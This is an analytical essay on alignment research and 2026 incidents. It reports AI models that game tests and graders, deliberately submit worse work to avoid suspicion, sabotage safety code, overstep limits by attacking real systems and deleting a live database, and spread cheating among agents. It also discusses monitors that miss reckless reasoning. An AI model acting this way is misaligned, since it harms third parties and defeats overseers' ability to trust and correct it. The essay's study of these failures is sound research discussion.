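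Both sides can use this result. If a model stored "write secure code" and "don't advocate slavery" as separate habits, training it on insecure code would not have changed what it said about slavery. The habits are evidently connected, much as optimists say, so the effects of good training should spread too. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

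Pessimists can answer that training on just 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of words in pretraining, changed many values at once. Developers routinely train models on datasets of this size without reading every example. Connected values are easier to teach but also easier to lose, so we can't tell from this result whether a particular training run will make a model's values better or worse. The change was also incomplete, since the retrained GPT-4o answered about four-fifths of the questions without hostility.

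The follow-up study's subtitle describes the effect as narrow training that "erodes" safety alignment. On this reading, good behaviour is superficial, and almost any further training would wear it away. The educational examples are evidence against the simplest form of this idea, because training on equally flawed code did not cause the same damage.

### Learning to cheat

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples by hand. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether something similar could arise from the kind of training companies already do. They studied reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For instance, if developers score a program by running tests on it, a model may alter the tests because that is easier than writing a program that works.

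The researchers first taught the model some of these tricks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and its behavior also got worse in ways nobody had rewarded. According to Intelligibberish's *Teach a Model to Cheat, Watch It Learn to Deceive* (2026), it reasoned deceptively in 50% of its responses to simple questions such as what its goals were, giving a reassuring answer while privately considering other aims. When it worked on code for a safety project, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time, reasoning that a good cheating detector could stop it from cheating.

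This looks like what pessimists predicted, since the model had learned from its score and had seen no hostile examples, but the researchers favour an explanation closer to Amodei's account of models as characters. Human writing associates cheating with lying and sabotage, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like the cheats described in its training text. They tested this by adding one line to the model's instructions during training, saying that cheating was acceptable here. The model still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct.

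mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a weblog post that quotes this explanation, objects that if the fix depends on the wording of a prompt, there is no fix. As a complaint about the remedy this is fair, because developers would still have a model that cheats. As evidence about the cause, though, the extra line is very useful. The score and the tricks were the same with or without it. If the sabotage had come simply from working out that detectors get in the way of cheating, permission to cheat should have made little difference.

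The experiment gives less reason to expect good training to spread widely. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but kept misbehaving in longer tasks it carried out on its own. More varied safety training worked better.

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the study exactly, because the training tasks and the model are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to replicate it with open models and tools, which found some of the same misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also taught the model ways to cheat, so their percentages describe what can follow from cheating, not how often ordinary training goes wrong.

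### Whom a model tries to please

The most direct test of the pessimists' prediction came in July 2026 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do what people want or whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training. Because the grader usually rewards what people want, a model's ordinary behaviour can't show which of the two it is following.

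They therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. For each belief, they had an AI write about 4,600 fictional documents, including news articles, company memos and training manuals. In one set, the grader gave higher scores for one way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred an equivalent way. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the belief about the grader must have caused the difference. They used training to instill the beliefs because a model that read these claims in its instructions might have disbelieved them or suspected a test.

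Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though it did poorly on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run that trained the model for ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a made-up European law. The model's preferences changed much less over the run in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

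Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran a second experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

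One way to compare the rows is by odds, the chance that the model breaks its promise divided by the chance that it keeps it. For the early checkpoint, the odds are 0.40/0.60 under one belief about the grader and 0.24/0.76 under the other, so changing the belief roughly doubles the odds. For the late checkpoint, the same change multiplies them by almost 70. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

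Before it saw the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. Learning that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour. But a model that is honest because it expects honesty to score well doesn't have that reason to be honest when nobody is scoring it or when the scoring is faulty. If developers penalise a lie, they may teach the model only that this grader penalises lies of this kind. An optimist might still find the result mildly reassuring, since developers decide what to reward.

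Pope and Turner may still be right that reward can shape a system without the system coming to want reward. Højmark and colleagues measured whether beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, and a model might respond to those beliefs for reasons other than wanting reward. But the late checkpoint changed its behaviour when it learned something new about the reward, so it was not just following habits that reward had once strengthened.

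Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. On the Python style tests, the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15. None of the fictional documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned.

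This is the best evidence so far for the pessimists' prediction, but it comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues concluded that later checkpoints' better recall of the documents didn't adequately explain the change. A bigger limitation for conclusions about models on sale is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and no company would release them in that state.

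Weaker signs do appear in released models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested it was aware of a grader, though it had written nothing about one. This will probably become harder to measure. In one of their transcripts, a model chose the answer users wanted because it guessed that a grader would reward it.

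### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Researchers have also begun to develop theories of why training would produce a model that thinks about its grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as reinforcement learning becomes more varied. This is because a habit such as checking the units in a physics problem earns rewards in only a few kinds of task, while working out what the grader wants can earn them in every kind.

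A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a company can afford 12 rounds of training, and each round doubles the strength of whatever earned the reward. At the start, reward-seeking is a thousand times weaker than the habit suited to each kind of task. If the company divides its rounds equally among the kinds of task, and reward-seeking carries over fully from one to another, then

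| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with each habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 times | 4,096 times | A thousandth as strong |
| 4 | 8 times | 4,096 times | Half as strong |
| 12 | 2 times | 4,096 times | Twice as strong |

The amount of training is the same in each row. Variety alone takes reward-seeking from negligible to dominant.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test claims they have so far mostly argued about in words. It likewise predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

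If variety has this effect, it is awkward for optimists, because varied training is also the usual way to make good behaviour carry over, and it helped in MacDiarmid's experiment. Reward-seeking works in every task, but sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works in every task that developers score properly, so it would gain from variety in the same way. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the scoring is wrong. If one task in a thousand rewards a cheat, a million training tasks include a thousand that favour reward-seeking over good faith. Developers may therefore gain more from finding those faulty tasks than from making training less varied, though finding them gets harder as models discover cheats that people wouldn't think of.

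### Attacks on real systems

Several incidents in 2026 gave evidence from outside planned experiments. In September, Anthropic examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model was taking part in a security exercise to break into a fictional system and retrieve a piece of data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it access, and it broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

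Anthropic at first described these as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers showed other copies of the model separate pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the story, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers reran the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

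Anthropic called the other fault recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination with other models and no goal beyond the exercise. The other models were also more open to correction. One stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going. Another became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

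This behavior doesn't fit Carlsmith's picture of a schemer. It fits Byrnes's description of a search for outcomes better, because the models treated evidence that they should stop as an obstacle to the task. But people under pressure to finish a job also rationalize, so the bias may come as much from imitating people as from searching for outcomes. Anthropic investigated its training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning runs but didn't increase during them.

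The absence of concealment in four cases isn't very reassuring. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, obtained the correct answers to a problem without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in August. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a developer into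 approving harmful code.

Newer models seem to do better. In a simulated version of the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, and thinks this may explain some of the improvement. If so, values can hold better from one generation to the next even as companies train models harder to get results. The o3 experiment doesn't contradict this, because that run had no alignment training.

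But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might also call that network simulated and take harmful actions, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can detect tests.

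The incidents also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's safeguards, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. A new monitor, tested afterwards on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, would have missed it because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation.

### Cheating that spreads from one AI to another

Companies increasingly run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and often work in teams. A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Google DeepMind set a swarm of 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems, and one agent found a way to trick the program that checked proofs. Import AI (2026) reports that the trick spread through a shared library of accepted work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*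 reports that the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after it started. About 9% of the agents dismissed the rules, and another 5% eventually cheated too. Others objected to the cheating without prompting from people.

It is hard to tell from one swarm of agents whether cheating spreads or whether agents inclined to cheat seek each other out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about a real incident in which agents probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

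Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, controlled what each agent saw in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and could instead report the fault or accept a failing mark. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

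Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat gives agents a method, which explains why they copied even rejected work, and that they also seem to treat acceptance as permission. When lone agents were told only that code passing the tests would be accepted, and saw no cheat, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

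These experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so they did not retrain the models' values. Agents broke the rule more readily after seeing others get away with it, and Vaid compares this with research finding the same in people. The effect partly persisted when no cheat was in view. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

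Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, and in a smaller experiment two warnings cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 in 80 to 2.

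These findings matter to the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy about whether many well-behaved AIs could restrain a few bad ones. Having many well-behaved AIs offers less protection if agents copy the worst of their neighbours, and copies of one model will tend to share the same weakness. The agents that objected in DeepMind's swarm and the effect of warnings give some support to LeCun's view that the well-behaved AIs could succeed.

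Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. So the weakness isn't inevitable at the present level of ability. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an older Claude copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

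### Low risk because of limited ability

None of this conduct came close to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. In October, METR published an outside opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove passages, but removed nothing.

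Their reasoning matters more than their verdict for the question of whether values hold. Roughly speaking,

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds

If an attempt would succeed only once in 10,000 times, the risk is at most 0.01%, even from a model that is certain to try. If the same model's chance of success rises to one in ten, the risk rises to 10%. A good safety record from when the chance was low would be little evidence that the model wouldn't try, because an attempt would almost certainly have failed.

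Anthropic's case also relies partly on its experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as one limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is roughly what Soares predicts. Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide after such a change, but a fairly good one if Christiano is right that dangerous abilities appear in weaker forms first.

More testing can reduce the uncertainty only so far. Claude Opus 5.5 followed a rule in 84 cases out of 84, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%, or 35,000 violations in a million similar tasks. Three thousand tests without a violation would lower the limit to about 0.1%, but only for tasks like the ones tested. No company can test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take control of its own data centre. A company can stage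 one, but the models most capable of using the opportunity will probably be the best at recognising that it is staged.

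## Whether AI failures are goal-directed or erratic

When a model breaks a rule in one test out of a thousand, it may have a goal of its own that it rarely gets a chance to pursue, or it may have made a mistake it wouldn't repeat. Most predictions of an AI takeover assume a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. These predictions are much less convincing if more capable systems fail mostly by acting inconsistently.

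### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He called this the "hot mess" theory. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they want incompatible things and sabotage their own plans. Language models seemed incoherent to him too. When one did something unexpected, it was almost never pursuing another clear goal, and a small change in the wording of the request could make it do something else.

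He tested the idea with a survey. Four people listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what something does. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each of three categories (AI models, living creatures and institutions), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

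These ratings are opinions, and the raters agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. The question also combined two different properties, having one simple goal and not working against oneself. A thermostat has a much simpler goal than Google, but that doesn't mean Google works against itself. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may miss the purpose behind intelligent behaviour. A crow, for example, may act as purposefully as a sea anemone but do many more things that we can't interpret.

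### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They did the work in a research programme run by Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was a co-author. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats, measured by how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is the part that changes between runs, measured by how widely the answers scatter around their average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. Then

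error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0% means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 100% means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 75% |

Model B is three times as incoherent as Model A, although it has less of both kinds of error. This is because it has removed nearly all of the error that repeats but a smaller share of the error that varies.

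The ratio is easier to understand when every result is a pass or a fail, as in the study's coding tasks. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so the incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. A model that fails 90% of the time is 10% incoherent, and one that fails 1% of the time is 99% incoherent.

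Incoherence also depends on how failures are spread across tests. Suppose one model always passes 90 tests out of 100 and always fails the other ten, while a second has a 90% chance of passing each test. Both fail 10% of the time, but the first is 0% incoherent and the second is 90% incoherent. More practice on those ten tests might fix the first model but wouldn't help the second.

### What the measurements showed

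Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI safety. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers on almost every run, though they chose this example because it was extreme.

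The clearest result was that incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared runs on the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate. However, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they used the extra time to catch mistakes.

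The link between incoherence and the pass rate doesn't explain the coding result. Errors grew with the number of actions, which by itself would tend to lower incoherence, but incoherence rose.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models were about as incoherent as smaller ones, or slightly more so, but that trend was noisy.

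The researchers also trained very small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Soares expects roughly the reverse in advanced AI, which he thinks will become competent before it has the right goal. But every training example here pointed towards the correct target, and the networks never had to choose between two goals that fitted the examples equally well, as the game-playing AI did when it learned to go right instead of going for the coin.

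### Does longer reasoning make a model erratic?

The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that even when runs on the same question are compared, longer runs could produce more scattered answers because of the questions, whichever model is answering. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. People who use these models for long tasks would see erratic results either way. But if the critique is right, we learn less from the experiment about the models, and therefore about their successors.

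Another experiment suggests that reasoning makes some mistakes more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference in behaviour must come from the reasoning. In all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match in the smaller model rose from 38% to 51%.

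The two studies can both be right. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues compared longer runs with shorter ones and counted switches between right and wrong answers as variance. Suppose a model is right half the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Its switches between right and wrong would count as variance, even though it always fails in the same way. If that mistake were an attempt to disable its monitoring, the consistency of its failures would worry people more than the switching.

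Failures also repeat on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that when a model attempted one of these tasks several times, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. But a model that can't do a task will also fail at it every time. Bias in these measurements includes this inability, so high bias alone doesn't show that a model is pursuing a wrong goal.

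Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, which did worse on the first steps of a task when asked for twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to be the largest cause. Models may therefore struggle with long tasks partly because they have more material to keep track of.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates three ways a model can fail. It may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for a danger it could easily have found, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post predicts that losing track accounts for most of the increase in incoherence on long tasks. To test this, researchers could take runs that went wrong and repeat the relevant instruction just before the harmful decision. If the model then behaved well, its values were probably fine and it had lost track of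 the instruction. The distinction matters because more training in good values would directly address only the bad choices.

### What the ratio leaves out

The most forceful criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the blogger RobertM, who imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a repeated error of 0.000001. By the paper's measure, the model is 99.9% incoherent, but that is no reason to believe it won't pursue goals contrary to human interests. The ratio describes the mixture of errors and doesn't measure how much harm they do. It would also rate a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent.

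The ratio can be misleading in practice. In the simulated security incident, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% to about 30% with Claude Mythos 5's successors. If we treat each harmful action as a failed test, incoherence rose from 20% to 70%, but only because the models improved by doing harm less often.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They said the name "coherence" had caused confusion, since their measure covers only how consistent a model's errors are from one run to the next. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". They also apologised for a hastily written summary and revised it. RobertM had also complained that they overstated the effect of model size, because larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. The revised summary describes the relationship between size and coherence as inconsistent, which fits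 the evidence better.

They replied that the ratio still had some use, because if a model's unintended goals changed from run to run, its copies would be less likely to work towards the same bad end. That would be a real advantage, but behaviour can vary while the goal stays fixed, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably but always tries to win. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by scoring results instead of actions, as the coding tests do, but they first have to know which result the model is pursuing.

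Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, because the tasks had known correct answers and none was designed to reveal a hidden plan. One of the researchers argued that a deceptive AI would still count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true in principle, but the bias would show up only if the tests included a situation in which the AI would act on its plan.

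Failures that look erratic may come from a consistent goal that the AI pursues only under a condition nobody recorded. Suppose an AI copies secret files whenever its monitoring is off, which happens by accident in one run out of a thousand. An observer who doesn't know about the monitoring sees harmful behaviour in 0.1% of runs and calculates an incoherence of 99.9%, so the failures look like rare accidents. Sorting the runs by whether the monitoring was on would show that the AI copied the files every time it was off and never when it was on. Its incoherence on the unmonitored runs is zero.

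Optimists can still find some support in the results. One reader of RobertM's post argued that a highly capable AI with the wrong goal ought to fail consistently, because it would know what served that goal and would usually do it. If the failures of very capable models really vary at random, that is evidence against Soares's sharp left turn. The argument is sound, but its weight depends on how hard researchers have looked for hidden triggers, which these experiments weren't designed to find.

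### Evidence of steadier aims

By other measures, however, larger models are more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences were consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can describe them. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate of cycles fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest.

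Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that people should worry if intelligence and coherence started to rise together, and in this result they did. But people with decent values also have few cycles in their preferences. The result shows that larger models can give answers that fit one ranking, but it doesn't indicate that they would act on that ranking during a long task. Inconsistent preferences are also different from the errors Hägele and colleagues measured, so a model could have orderly preferences and still fail erratically.

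Anthropic reported that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the main risks it was assessing, but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. This behavior is neither clearly goal-directed nor clearly erratic. A model with no lasting goal of its own can still be consistently reckless in pursuing the tasks it is assigned, and over a million separate tasks this would produce a pattern of harm without any long-term plan.

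### Powerful and inconsistent

Even if advanced AI turns out to be erratic, it could still take control away from people. Humans are inconsistent, yet they decide what happens to gorillas and forests. One critic of the 2023 survey pointed out that it rated the US Congress among the least coherent organisations, but that few people would feel safe if Congress could achieve anything it wanted.

Sohl-Dickstein recognised the problem and suggested that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with 10 units of ability that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective ability of 8, while one with 100 units that applies only 30% coherently has an effective ability of 30. The second wastes far more of its ability but is still nearly four times as effective. Under this formula, more able systems become less effective only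 if coherence falls proportionally faster than ability rises, and the survey didn't measure whether it does.

Instrumental convergence also applies to a system whose goals keep changing. If an AI's goal is to catalogue beetles on Monday but to write sonnets on Tuesday, more computers would be useful to it on both days. It might waste some of what it gathered on Monday, but its demand for resources would persist.

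Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves through an enormous number of possible states as it generates text, and only a tiny fraction of such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM quotes the reply that only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, yet training produces ones that do. The researchers answered that this was their point, since almost any useful property takes work to produce. But AI companies are already working hard to make models finish long tasks, so the argument doesn't give much reason to expect inconsistency to last.

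### Accidents and takeovers

Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Erratic behaviour in an AI gives some protection against elaborate plots but makes accidents more likely. Suppose a takeover needs 100 steps and any failed step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed in about 0.6% of attempts, and most failed attempts would give people a chance to notice. An accident, however, may need only one bad step. If many copies of an AI together take ten million actions a day and one in a million causes a serious accident, they will cause about ten a day.

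That protection fades as AI improves. At 99% reliability per step, the 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Incoherence could rise even as reliability improves, because it describes only the errors that remain. The researchers argued in reply to RobertM that companies are trying to reduce the total error, not change the mixture. But the total determines whether a long plan works, and an AI needs much the same reliability to run a company's project for a month as it does to plot for a month.

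Erratic and goal-directed failures also call for different remedies. If three copies of an AI each make a wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the repeated error stayed essentially the same. Voting would not help if the copies shared a wrong goal, because they would outvote anyone who objected. Voting also works less well when wrong answers tend to match, which makes Althoubi's results a reason for caution.

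Voting across repeated runs has to happen before anyone acts on the answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Running the assistant again would not have restored the data. A person or a separate system has to approve irreversible actions beforehand, which slows the work and gives companies a reason to skip approval.

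Sohl-Dickstein thought erratic AI would be less surprising than single-minded AI, which could cooperate until its goal conflicted with ours. He expected an erratic AI to be visibly erratic at every stage of its development. He is probably right about the general tendency, but individual accidents can be very hard to foresee because even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce such an accident, whereas a goal-directed failure has a cause they can look for and recreate.

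Engineers in other industries treat reliability as a separate problem from average performance. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of 15 AI models released over 24 months, including whether they gave the same results when run again. They found that reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. They kept harmful violations out of their overall score because an AI that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would look excellent on average.

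Even if the hot mess theory is right about models' spontaneous mistakes, pessimists can keep most of their argument. Hägele and colleagues distinguish a model's failure to do what training rewarded from the developers' failure to reward what they wanted. As models get more capable, they should do what was rewarded more reliably, so flaws in what was rewarded will make up more of the remaining error. The researchers therefore recommend relatively more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. The o3 experiment is a reason to take this concern seriously, because more training made the model side more strongly with its supposed grader. The theory is a better argument against expecting an AI to acquire some unrelated goal by chance and pursue it single-mindedly.

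People who expect gradual progress also have to take accidents seriously. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that erratic failures are the more urgent danger, because commercial pressure is leading companies to put unreliable agents into almost everything. Each failure might cause only an outage, a lost payment or a corrupted record. But if enough of them happened at once, the people and institutions that normally repair such damage could fall behind, even if no AI had intended the damage.
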